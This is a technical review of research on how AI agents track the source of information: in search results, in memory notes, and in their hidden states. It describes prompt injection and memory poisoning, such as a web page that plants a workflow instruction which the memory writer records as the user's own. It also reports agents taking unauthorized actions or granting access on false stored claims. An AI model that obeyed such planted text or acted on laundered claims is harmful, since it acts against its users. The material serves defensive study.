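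A stricter test would use invented facts and a search engine that runs during the test. Suppose a tester invents a museum and adds two pages about it to the search index. A page titled as a city archive says that the museum opened in 1911, and a page titled as a travel blog says 1926. The tester can then proceed as follows:

1. **Ask without search.** The model should abstain or guess. The tester should discard any invented fact that it gets right more often than chance would allow.
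2. **Run the search and check the log.** The log should show that the text with each date reached the model. If the model saw only a short extract, the date may have been missing.
3. **Swap the identities.** The tester exchanges the titles and web addresses of the two pages and keeps their text and order the same. If the model prefers the archive, its answer should change from 1911 to 1926. If it keeps answering 1911, it is probably responding to the text or its position. The citation should always name the page that now contains the date in the answer. Search engines can use titles for ranking, so the tester may have to fix the order of the results.
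4. **Remove one page at a time.** The tester should also remove an unrelated page and repeat some runs unchanged. If removing the archive changes the answer in 40 of 50 runs and removing the unrelated page changes it in 5, the difference is 70 percentage points. If several pages give the same date, the tester should also remove them together.
5. **Change the date on one page.** An answer based on that page should change with it, but rewording the page without changing the date should have no effect. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that an agent responded correctly to 92% of paraphrases but only 69% of edits that changed the meaning. Where token probabilities are available, the tester can compare the two dates' probabilities with no page, the original page and the edited page, as *Search From the Start* (2026) does.
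6. **Ask later where the answer came from.** If the pages are still in the conversation, the model can find the right one by matching the date, even if it didn't use that page. To prevent this, the tester can have a later search return an exact copy of the page under a different title, after the model has answered. Both pages now match the answer equally well, but only the one that arrived before the answer could have influenced it.

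The model can still answer the later question by rereading the conversation and working out which page arrived first, without needing to remember how it produced its earlier answer. This is a legitimate way to track a source, but it works only if the host keeps the search results and their order in the conversation.

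## Testing memory: whether the source survives storage

A memory system usually keeps notes instead of the original conversation, so in a later session the model can't reread the conversation to find a source. If a stranger emails the agent a new address for Alice, the source of the address can get lost at four points before the agent uses it:

1. When a model writes the note, it can keep the address and leave out the sender.
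2. When the software stores the note, it can discard attached data, such as a field that names the sender.
3. When the software retrieves the note, it can paste the text into the prompt without the attached data.
4. When the model uses the note, it can ignore a source that the prompt does include.

The first three are failures to preserve the source, and the last is a failure to use it. A tester has to inspect both the stored note and the final prompt to tell these failures apart. Errors can also enter the claim itself when the system writes the note. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) trains memory writers not to omit, corrupt or invent information. Systems that keep rewriting their notes repeat the risk each time. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that some agents eventually did worse than they had with no memory.

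Software can lose a source even when the model makes no mistake. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in IBM's products that merges lessons from an agent's past runs into guidelines. An early version rebuilt each merged guideline's data from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of lessons behind the guideline and a tag, needed by another team, for the method that had produced it. The software now checks after every merge that the counts still add up to the original number of lessons.

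### Sources within a single conversation

A model can also misjudge a source before any memory system has rewritten the text. Psychologists call a person's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined "reality monitoring". *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of this ability for six open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second, while in others it received only the first and had to think of a second. It then had to say whether the second word came from the user or from itself.

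When the question followed immediately, all six models recognized all of their own words. Their accuracy on supplied words varied, and Gemma 3 12B scored only 47.9% in one version of the test. Some of these errors began when the model miscopied a word. If the user supplies "bed" and the model writes "pillow", it is unclear whether the user or the model should count as the second word's source.

In a second experiment, the models went through all the pairs before answering any questions about them. They now did better on supplied words (66.4%) than on their own (47.6%), for an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was well below its earlier level even on words the models had copied correctly, so miscopying doesn't explain the drop.

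The gap between the two kinds of word mostly reflects a habit of answering "supplied". A model that gave that answer 75% of the time at random would score 75% on supplied words and 25% on its own. Ranjan and colleagues separated this bias from real discrimination with a standard measure:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of its own words that the model labels as its own, $F$ is the share of supplied words that it labels as its own, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. If the model labels both kinds as its own equally often, $d'$ is 0. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.01 with five words of each kind and 1.62 with ten. With the correction for small samples, a perfect score would be about 2.8 on the shorter list and 3.4 on the longer one.

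Telling the models after each answer whether it was right barely changed average accuracy (57.4% without feedback, 56.6% with it), but it removed the average bias toward "supplied". Its effects on individual models differed. On the shorter list, Llama 3.3 70B improved to 2.28 but tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, which means it tended to swap the two answers. Its answers still carried information about the source, so it would be wrong to conclude from its low accuracy alone that it couldn't tell the words apart.

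People make some of the same errors. In earlier studies with similar word pairs, participants did much better than chance but often mistook words they had imagined for words they had seen. Most of the models did worse than these participants after the delay. The comparison is only qualitative because the human studies had different designs and numbers of trials.

The models wrote both kinds of word in their replies, but only the supplied words also appeared in the user's messages. If the early messages were still in the prompt, a model could have answered by checking them, so this was a failure to use an available source. Ranjan and colleagues left the limit on conversation length at the software's default, and longer lists and feedback both lengthen the conversation. Anyone repeating the test should confirm that the first pairs still fit in the prompt.

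### What memory writers keep

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests memory consolidation with AuthMem-Bench, which contains 350 matched pairs of conversations. In one pair, a user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, the user adds that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the user doesn't mention a home city, but the result of the policy lookup includes a third-party report that it is Asterhaven. A model then turns each conversation into notes. "The user's home city is Asterhaven" is a fair note on the first conversation, but as a note on the second it leaves out the fact that the user never said so.

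Zhan and colleagues built the pairs from 50 customer-service conversations and seven kinds of error, such as recording an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. Under their policy, a user's claim can determine a later action, but a claim from the assistant or a tool can do so only with the user's approval. They call it an upgrade when a note presents an unapproved claim as a plain fact, preference, decision or rule.

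The study tested seven sets of writing instructions with each of seven models. Five sets were adapted from the memory products Mem0 (two versions), LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and the other two were written for the study. All seven used a common format, so the results apply to the instructions rather than to the products as shipped.

All but one of the 49 combinations produced at least one upgrade in 350 cases, and the rates varied widely. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 2.6% under one set of Mem0 instructions and 44.3% under Letta's. The one combination without upgrades, GPT-5.5 with the same Mem0 instructions, stored none of the 350 unapproved claims, so it could not lose their sources.

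Averaged over all 49 combinations, the writers upgraded 17.8% of unapproved claims, stored 8.2% with the source intact and omitted 74.0%. They therefore stored 26.0% of the claims, and the share of stored claims that they upgraded was

$$\frac{17.8}{17.8 + 8.2} \approx 68\%$$

The 17.8% is useful for estimating how many bad notes a system would produce from conversations like these. The 68% is a better measure of whether a stored claim keeps its source, because a writer can lower the 17.8% just by storing less. These writers also omitted 38.5% of the claims that users had made themselves.

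The upgrade rate can be misleading. It was almost the same for three sets of instructions, between 16.0% and 17.1%, but the share of stored claims that were upgraded was 47% for LangMem, 50% for the second Mem0 version and 96% for one of the researchers' own sets. LangMem's instructions were to mark reported information as uncertain, Mem0's were to attribute information correctly, and the researchers' were not to add provenance data.

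To reduce omissions, Zhan and colleagues put tags around the claim and told the models to store it. The models stored 83.5% of unapproved claims, but the upgrade rate rose to 55.8%. When the researchers also told the models to preserve who had said what and whether the user had endorsed it, the upgrade rate fell to 9.9%, and the models still stored 82.5% of the claims. The table gives the results by model.

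| Model | Unapproved claims stored | Upgraded, share of all claims | Upgraded, share of stored claims | Upgraded when told to store the claim | Upgraded when also told to keep the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 47% | 44.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% | 56.3% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% | 59.1% | 6.6% |
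| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% | 61.4% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% | 55.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 70% | 59.1% | 8.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest upgrade rate under ordinary instructions and the lowest when told to keep the source. It could evidently tell the sources apart but didn't record them unless asked. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main vulnerability is in the underlying model, and the choice of model did account for 63% of the variation in upgrade rates, compared with 21% for the instructions. But the instructions accounted for 66% of the variation in the share of claims stored with the source intact, and the model for 20%.

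These results don't show how the models identified the source. The paired conversations differ in wording as well as in the role of the message that carries the claim. In the Asterhaven example, a writer could preserve the source by copying the phrase "a third-party report says", without using the tool role. Zhan and colleagues also used the tags, which pointed out the claim that mattered, whenever they tested the instruction to keep sources. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classified the notes, and a majority vote with two other models would have changed fewer than 1% of its verdicts.

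### What agents do with the stored note

In a separate experiment, Zhan and colleagues skipped the writing step and gave seven models a prepared note. The user then made a request that depended on a detail in the note, such as the user's home city. The correct action was to use the detail if it had come from the user, and otherwise to ask or decline.

| Contents of the memory | Used an unapproved claim | Used an approved claim |
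|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim without its source, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in words and an authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the note omitted the source, the approved and unapproved cases gave the model the same information, so no model could have told them apart. The similar rates in the first row therefore follow from the design. Kawada and Kellis's proof describes the same situation, where two origins produce the same text. The general warning made the models more reluctant to act in both cases, so it reduced correct actions as well as mistakes.

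The 40.5% is a failure to use a stored source, because the note stated where the claim came from. The labels worked much better than the source in words, but only the labels came with an explanation of what they permitted, so some of the improvement may come from the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini still used 13.4% of unapproved claims when it had the source, the label and the explanation.

Zhan and colleagues then tested the whole process. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes, Qwen3.7-Max reread the original conversation to identify the message behind each note, and ordinary code converted that message's role into a label and stored it. Gemini later received the notes and decided what to do. It took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. Its success with approved claims was essentially unchanged, at 40.0% with labels and 39.7% without.

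Labels could affect only the claims that Gemini had stored. It had stored only 139 of the 350 unapproved claims, so the 59 errors were 42.4% of the cases where an error was possible. It had stored 256 of the approved claims and used 139 of them correctly without labels and 140 with them.

The true error rate could also be above zero. On the 70 pairs that Zhan and colleagues held back while choosing the models, errors fell from 10 to 0. But a system with a true error rate of 4% would make no errors in 70 independent cases about 6% of the time, and these cases may not be independent because they come from only ten conversations.

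The labeling rule is also too crude for many agents. It treats everything from a tool as unendorsed, so Alice's address from the company directory would get the same label as the stranger's. The benchmark doesn't penalize this, because every action it permits depends on something the user said. An email agent with these labels might have to ask the user to confirm every address it looked up.

### Firm wording and named sources

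Consolidation can remove signs of a speaker's doubt as well as the speaker's name. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied an agent that uses stored clearance levels to grant access requests, deny them or pass them to a person. Alice's true level was "viewer", but the conversation included a passing remark that a user had mentioned her promotion to admin. Kwon ran the actual Mem0 and LangMem systems, and both turned all five phrasings of the remark into a firm statement that Alice was an admin. A control that stored each message word for word kept the original phrasing.

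The same thing can happen to a remark that used to be true. Kwon wrote longer sessions in which Alice really was an admin at first but later lost that status. When the session included the change, Mem0 and LangMem both updated the note, and the agent granted no improper requests. When the change happened outside the session, the notes still listed her as an admin, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

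Kwon tested whether the missing doubt or the missing source mattered more by putting different versions of the false claim directly into the prompt, with no memory system. Five models decided the same set of requests for each version.

| Claim in the prompt | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% in all five models |
| The same claim, attributed to a user | 81% in three models, 79% and 47% in the others |
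| The same claim, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% in all five |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% in two models, 24% to 40% in three |
| "Rumor has it" that Alice is an admin | 0% in four models, 40% in one |
| A user "thinks" that Alice is an admin | 0% in all five |
| Recorded but "never verified" | 0% or 1% in all five |

Kwon concludes that the agents respond to the confidence of the wording and not to the source. The claim about wording is well supported, but the claim about the source needs a qualification. The 81% rate was effectively the maximum, because the models were already granting every request that the false clearance would cover. Naming the system of record therefore could not have raised the rate. Naming a user could have lowered it, but did so substantially only in Claude Haiku 4.5.

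This seems to conflict with Liao and colleagues' source-label experiments, in which an untrusted label roughly halved a competing claim's effect on the scores, but the setups differed. Liao and colleagues gave the models a policy about which sources could settle a decision and included other evidence in the prompts. Kwon's agents had a single claim about Alice's clearance and no rule against accepting a user's word for it. When Kwon added a directory that listed Alice as a viewer, all three models tested followed it and granted nothing improper.

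Liao and colleagues' labels may also work partly by expressing doubt. "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL" marks information as unreliable as well as external, whereas "a user states" only identifies the source. A tester could separate the effects of doubt and source by pairing both firm and hedged wording with both permitted and prohibited sources, under a written policy. If the source itself matters, a firm claim from a prohibited source should lose its influence, and a hedged claim should keep more influence when it comes from a permitted source than from a prohibited one.

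Some hedges have almost no effect. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the firm claim, and the fifth still granted 68% of requests. This may help explain why the models in Zhan and colleagues' experiment so often acted on notes that stated the source in words. A note that begins "A third-party report says" counts as preserving the source when it is written, but an agent can still treat the rest of the sentence as fact.

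Adding an "unverified" tag beside Mem0's firm note reduced improper grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Instructing the memory writer to keep the speaker's doubt worked better, reducing improper grants from 45% to 10% in a separate test without weakening firm statements. The instruction doesn't protect against someone who states a falsehood confidently.

Kwon's experiments used small sets of constructed cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents make such errors. Kwon also points out that granting access based on a stored clearance would be correct if the organization's policy allowed it.

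### Keeping the source outside the note

In a memory poisoning attack, someone who knows how a memory system rewrites text plants a claim for an agent to store and act on later. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the rewriting and the later action separately in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In one of their examples, a web page contains an instruction for the agent to resume a certain workflow in future monitor setups. The memory writer stores this as the user's own workflow, so in a later task the user appears to support following it.

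On cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, six small or older writer models gave outside text this kind of false authority in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The agent didn't always act on the notes. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote them, it misrepresented the source in 99.0% of cases, but the agent took the unauthorized action in only 8.3%. A tester who looked only at actions would have missed almost all the damaged notes, which might still cause harm in another task.

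Asking the model to record the source in the text of its notes did not reduce unauthorized actions. On a set of artificial cases, Qwen2.5-3B's ordinary notes led to unauthorized actions 86.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% for notes written with instructions to preserve provenance. On the AgentDojo cases, the rate rose from 8.3% to 21.9% with those instructions. The AuthMem-Bench results show that newer models are much better at recording sources when asked, but that a written source alone gives limited protection when an agent acts.

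The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose keeps the record of origin outside the model's control. The platform notes which channel each piece of content came through and whether the user confirmed anything, and the memory writer can't edit these fields. It ranks authority in the order unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim in a note gets no more authority than its least authoritative source:

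$$\text{authority}(\text{claim}) \le \min_i\, \text{authority}(\text{source}_i)$$

If a note combines the user's request to remember Alice's details with the stranger's address for her, the address still has only external authority. Before a tool runs, the software matches the values in the tool call to stored notes and checks whether the least trusted match has enough authority for the risk of the action. Outside content is enough for reading a page, but sending an email requires the user's confirmation. When a trusted tool reads outside data, as a browser does when it loads a web page, its output has the lower authority of that data.

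No unauthorized high-risk action passed this check in the main tests, and the confirmed actions went through. Like Leong's results with signed records, these results largely follow from fixed rules. The comparison with no defense is also hard to interpret. On the AgentDojo cases with notes written by Qwen2.5-14B, legitimate actions succeeded 4.2% of the time without the defense and 100% with it. A check that only blocks actions can't produce such an increase, so the notes or the scoring must also have differed between the two conditions.

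Tests with damaged records are more informative because they show what the remedy depends on. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, unauthorized actions succeeded 8.8% of the time. The rate was 11.2% when they marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were. When they deleted 20% of the provenance data, no unauthorized actions succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%.

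### Whether the model or the software tracked the source

As with Leong's checker, good results for Xu and colleagues' system aren't evidence that the model tracks provenance, because the check never relies on how the model represents a source.

In Zhan and colleagues' system, Qwen3.7-Max matched notes to messages while it could still read the original conversation, so it didn't have to remember anything. Code kept track of the source by storing the resulting labels until the later task, when Gemini 3.1 Pro read them and followed the accompanying explanation. The fall from 16.9% to 0.0% therefore shows that Gemini responds to labels in its prompt, much like the models in the tests that change only a label.

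Other developers assign this job to the software. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a phone assistant whose memory manager labels each note with its speaker and source, keeps the original dialogue and prevents stored text from raising its own trust level. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, store raw evidence, search cues and supported claims as separate types of record, and treat only supported claims as facts. Their system beat earlier ones on two memory benchmarks, especially on questions that required source tracking. Because they changed the memory's structure, the gain belongs to the whole system and might disappear if the same model used a different store.

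To test whether the model itself uses stored source labels, a tester can swap the labels on two notes and leave their text unchanged. If it does, the tool calls it proposes should change. The tester has to log the proposed calls as well as the calls that run, because a check outside the model could account for all of the difference in which calls run.

A stricter test removes the attached data, so that only the model's own writing can show where the address came from. One copy of the model reads the stranger's email and writes a note, and a fresh copy receives only that note and a request to send Alice the contract. In a matched run, the user supplies the same address. If the second copy uses the address when it came from the user but asks first when it came from the stranger, the note has preserved the source and the second copy has used it. The tester should then add "the user has confirmed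 this address" to the stranger's email. If the first copy records this as the user's confirmation, it is relying on claimed provenance, even though the email arrived in a tool message.

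## Looking inside the model for a record of origin

An agent that sends Alice's contract to a stranger's address may not have tracked where the address came from, or it may have tracked the source but not used it. Its output looks the same in both cases. Researchers who have a model's parameters can look for the difference in its hidden states. They use probes to read a property from these lists of numbers, and interventions to test whether changing the numbers changes the output. Most of this work uses open-weight models, because outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of closed ones.

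### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

To build a probe for message roles, a researcher runs the model on prompts with known roles, saves the hidden states and fits a simple classifier to them. A common type gives each role $r$ a list of weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$, then estimates the probability that a token with hidden state $h$ belongs to that role:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_s e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

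The sum in the denominator covers all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. The probe is linear because each role's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts not used in training.

A probe can use any feature that separates its training examples. In ordinary conversations, users ask questions and tools return data, so a probe trained on these conversations could identify user messages by detecting questions. Some probes meant to distinguish retrieved answers from remembered ones had a similar weakness, because they partly detected whether the answer was visible in the prompt.

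Even a probe that reads the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if an address came from a tool and 0 if it came from the user. The second, $h_2$, measures how well the address matches Alice's name. A probe can read the source from $h_1$ with perfect accuracy, but if the model scores each address as $0 \times h_1 + 3 \times h_2$, changing $h_1$ has no effect on the score.

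Activation patching tests for such an effect. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the corresponding place in the second, and lets the second run continue. For example, Alice's address could appear in a tool result in one run and the same address in a user message in the other. If copying the address's hidden states between the runs changes whether the agent uses it, the copied states must contain something that affects the decision. Because the address is the same in both runs, the effect must come from its context, which includes its position and the surrounding text as well as the role of the message.

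A related method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a hidden state. The direction could be, for example, the average difference between the hidden states for tool messages and those for user messages. Any large enough disturbance can change a model's output, so researchers also add a random direction of the same size and compare the results.

### Probes for message roles

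In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell trained probes to identify a text's role without relying on that role's usual writing style. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and wrapped a copy of each passage in the tags for each of five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the same passages appeared in every role, their content gave no clue to the role. They excluded the hidden states of the tags themselves and added random filler so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role either.

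They then applied the probes to a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They tested the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside one pair of user tags. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to each text's original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
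| The model's own reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Because all the text was in user tags, the probe should have classed all of it as the user's. Instead, it gave the reasoning an average user score of only 2%, and the assistant's text only 1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model infers roles from style, and that style overrides the tags when the two conflict. Position may also be a cue, because each piece of reasoning came directly between a question and an answer, as reasoning normally does.

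To check this beyond one conversation, they used 200 conversations in which real users wrote the messages and the model under test wrote the replies. They put each conversation in tool tags and looked at how the probes classified the users' messages and the model's replies.

| Model | User text in user tags: user score | User text in tool tags: user score | User text in tool tags: tool score | Assistant text in tool tags: assistant score |
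|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

Moving the users' text from user tags to tool tags raised its tool score by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, but the text still looked far more like a user message than a tool result.

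The model may still keep track of the tag when the tool score is low, because the probe reads only the directions that tags produce in neutral web text, and the hidden states could also record the tag in another direction. Yang and colleagues' experiment with message boundaries suggests that at least some models keep this information, since they obeyed the same wording at very different rates depending on whether the markers were real or lookalikes. The role probes give good evidence that style and tags affect the same part of the hidden state, but they don't establish that style is the model's only information about where text came from.

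These probes also can't test whether a model distinguishes sources that share a role, such as the company directory and a random web page.

### Do role scores predict behavior?

Ye and colleagues ran a gpt-oss-20b agent 1,000 times on web pages that contained the same unauthorized command surrounded by different text. The agent obeyed the command in 2% of runs in the group with the lowest user scores for it and 70% of runs in the group with the highest. Ye and colleagues also found that a model can trust outside text written like a model's reasoning as it trusts its own reasoning.

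The surrounding text sometimes named a source for the command, which could have affected obedience directly. When the researchers adjusted for the named source, the user score still predicted what the agent did. They estimated that a score 10 percentage points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of obeying. However, they changed the score only by changing the text, and the text could have raised both the score and the obedience rate without the score affecting obedience. A causal test would keep the text fixed and change only the hidden states. Zverev and colleagues did something close to this when they switched the embeddings of an instruction, but their models had been specially trained to use that signal.

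Role scores can also reflect position. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the 100th token. The message got an average system score of about 5%, while untagged text near the start got close to 100%. System messages normally come first, so gpt-oss-20b may have learned to treat early text as system text. It may also have had little training on system messages in the middle of a conversation, which would make this an unusually hard test of the tag.

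In another 160 prompts, the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of system to user scores predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length and 0.5 for guessing. The internal scores therefore helped predict the model's choice, but were far from reliable in individual cases.

### Separating a source from the words that name it

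Leong tested whether models represent a source separately from the formatting and words that identify it. All the results here come from the corrected October 2026 version.

Leong presented each of 120 instructions, with identical wording, as a system message, a user message, a retrieved document and a memory record. In four open-weight models, linear probes identified the format with 97.5 to 100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of this signal was present after the first layer, when the model had done very little processing. The probes could have been detecting delimiters and positions, and accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters.

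A second experiment controlled for these cues. Leong built 2,160 prompts from 60 instructions for each of two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The prompts attributed the instruction either to the user or to retrieved context, in either the first or the third person. The role markers and the instruction stayed the same, and Leong balanced quotation marks and the position of the text. Leong then tested whether a probe could identify the source in phrasings absent from its training.

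Within the first-person prompts, the probes scored 0.99 in Qwen and 1.00 in Llama. Within the third-person prompts, they scored 0.95 in both. On these figures alone, both models would seem to represent the source in a way that doesn't depend on a particular phrase. Three controls undermined that interpretation:

- **Synonyms.** A probe separated "I am instructing you" from "I hereby order" with a score of 1.0. Both phrases attribute the instruction to the same source, so the probe must have been reading the wording.
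- **The first layer.** Accuracy there was already 0.58 in Qwen and 0.83 in Llama, above a limit set in advance. Information available that early is likely to come from the words themselves.
- **A change of grammatical person.** Probes trained on first-person prompts and tested on third-person ones, or the reverse, scored 0.42 and 0.33 in Qwen and 0.50 and 0.54 in Llama. Guessing gives 0.50, so the probes had not found a consistent direction for the source.

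Before collecting data, Leong fixed an analysis plan that included a stopping rule. If first-layer accuracy exceeded a set limit, Leong would treat the experiment as unable to show whether the models had an abstract record of provenance. Both models exceeded the limit. The analysis script left out some of the plan's safeguards, but the stopping rule took precedence, so the omissions didn't affect this verdict.

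The probe results are uninterpretable, but the model may still contain a record of the source. The probes could succeed by reading the attribution phrase, so their success didn't show whether the model had also represented the source. It might represent the source in a form that a linear probe can't read, or use different directions for first-person and third-person text. Qwen's scores below 0.50 are compatible with the last possibility, because a probe that tends to give reversed answers is still detecting some signal.

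Another limit of the design was that the role markers were identical, so only the wording indicated who had issued the instruction. Even an ideal result would have shown only that the model represents a message's claimed provenance, not that it represents the message's role or authenticated origin.

In a separate set of prompts, a probe trained on one group of authority words transferred almost perfectly to synonyms. Leong attributes the high scores to superficial features that differ between the groups of prompts, rather than to the models representing the words' meaning, because probes also separated groups with meaningless labels. They did so with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00, even when Leong tested them on new instructions or new labels.

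### Why removing the tags had opposite effects

Leong's probes could no longer distinguish the sources once the delimiters were removed, but the role probes still identified the reasoning, user messages and replies in the tomato conversation without tags. The two experiments removed the markers from different kinds of text, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

Leong used the same instruction for every source, so removing the markers and delimiters left little or nothing to distinguish the four versions. The drop to chance therefore confirms that the markers supplied the signal, but it doesn't show that models need markers to infer a role from ordinary text.

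Ye and colleagues also used identical text across roles, but only to train their probes. In the test conversation, the text differed by role. The user greeted the model and asked questions, the reasoning consisted of terse notes about what the user wanted, and the assistant wrote a formatted guide. These differences remained after the tags were gone.

The role probes would also have performed at chance on untagged copies of one web passage. If Leong had used text typical of each source, some signal would probably have survived the removal of the delimiters. Both results are consistent with a model that responds to markers and style, and neither requires a record of origin independent of those cues.

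### Patching planted and harmless instructions

Syed and Yasaei looked for the internal basis of their channel-swap results in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. Llama had resisted planted instructions more in the tool channel, while GPT-OSS had resisted them less there. For each of their 50 cases with an instruction in a tool's description, they wrote a harmless instruction of the same length and placed both instructions in the tool description and in the user message.

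Linear probes trained and tested on the same channel distinguished planted from harmless instructions with 87 to 99% accuracy in Llama and 94 to 100% in GPT-OSS. Llama's probes were 2 to 12 percentage points more accurate on user messages than on tool outputs, although the researchers had predicted a clearer internal signal in the tool channel, where Llama resisted planted instructions more. Probes trained on one channel did little better than guessing on the other, scoring 50% and 55% at the deepest layer tested in Llama.

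Syed and Yasaei then patched the hidden state of the prompt's last token, one layer at a time. They copied the state from the run with the planted instruction into the run with the harmless one, and also did the reverse. For the first kind of patch, they measured

$$\Delta = \cos(\hat{p}, p_{\text{planted}}) - \cos(\hat{p}, p_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the list of next-token probabilities after the patch, and the other two lists come from the unpatched runs. The cosine measures how similar two lists are, so a positive score means the patch moved the output toward the run that supplied the hidden state. The score for the reverse patch swaps the two terms so that a positive score means the same thing.

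In Llama, the value was about 0.09 in both directions at layers 48 and 64 of 80. It was near zero at layer 32 and negative at layer 16. The two unpatched runs began with different tokens in only 6 of the 50 cases, which left little room for a larger average. In those six cases, patching at the later layers produced the planted run's first token five times, and the reverse patch produced the harmless run's first token all six times. In GPT-OSS, patching at the first layer restored 8% of the difference between the runs, and patching at the last layer restored 100%.

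These patches show that the last token's hidden state carries information about the two instructions, and that this information affects the output. The 100% figure is less informative than it sounds, because a model computes the next token from the last token's state at the final layer, so replacing that state has to reproduce the entire difference.

The patches also compared planted with harmless content only within a single channel and never exchanged a user message for a tool description, so they can't show that either model has a record of the channel. The poor transfer between channels suggests that the hidden states differ by channel in some way, but this could be because wording and position also differ between a tool description and a user message.

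Syed and Yasaei conclude that the models encode the signal in a nonlinear form that probes miss. This conclusion is hard to accept as stated because the probes were highly accurate within each channel. Patching copies the whole hidden state, including everything a linear probe can read, so a successful patch doesn't show whether the encoding is nonlinear. A more direct experiment would put the same instruction in each channel in turn and patch between the two runs.

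### A readable verdict with little effect

Kawada and Kellis give the clearest case of information that can be read from a model's hidden states but that the model barely uses. The information concerns whether an answer is valid, not where it came from. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, so checking the last digit rules out 138 but not 137. They looked for a direction in the hidden states that separated wrong answers that pass such a check from those that fail it.

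They found such a direction in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. On new problems, it scored 0.840 in Llama and 0.752 in Gemma, compared with about 0.47 when they shuffled the labels. They then steered each model along its direction. In two separate sets of problems, this shifted Gemma's preference between answers 4.3 and 7.5 times as much as steering along a random direction did. It shifted Llama's preference slightly less than the random direction did.

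Steering also changed the answers Gemma wrote. Across the range of steering strengths, the share of supplied answers that Gemma accepted rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's share barely changed. Probes read the verdict more accurately in Llama, so a tester who ranked the models by probe accuracy would have wrongly concluded that Llama was the one using the check.

A steering experiment can fail even if the model uses the information being tested. Leong steered seven models along a direction that separated system text from memory text, and in 1,895 trials, none of them stopped mentioning the delete tool. But in a stricter repeat on Qwen2.5-32B, the steered text was identical to the original in all 400 trials, so the intervention may have been too weak. In two other models, random directions changed the text about as often as the source direction did. Leong also checked the method by steering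 along a direction associated with refusals, which substantially changed refusal wording in only two of the seven models. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models use source information.

Kawada and Kellis's result for Llama is stronger, because they steered at many layers and the same procedure worked in Gemma. But the result applies to only one direction, so Llama could still use information about validity elsewhere in its hidden states.

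They also traced how a supplied answer reaches the output. When they blocked Llama from attending to the supplied number in layers 20 to 28, the log-probability of that answer changed by 1.43, which means its probability changed by a factor of about four. Blocking a random part of the question changed the log-probability by 0.005. This is good evidence that the model reads its answer from the supplied text. Blocking attention to one retrieved page in a similar way could help show whether an answer depends on that page, but not whether the model represents the page's origin.

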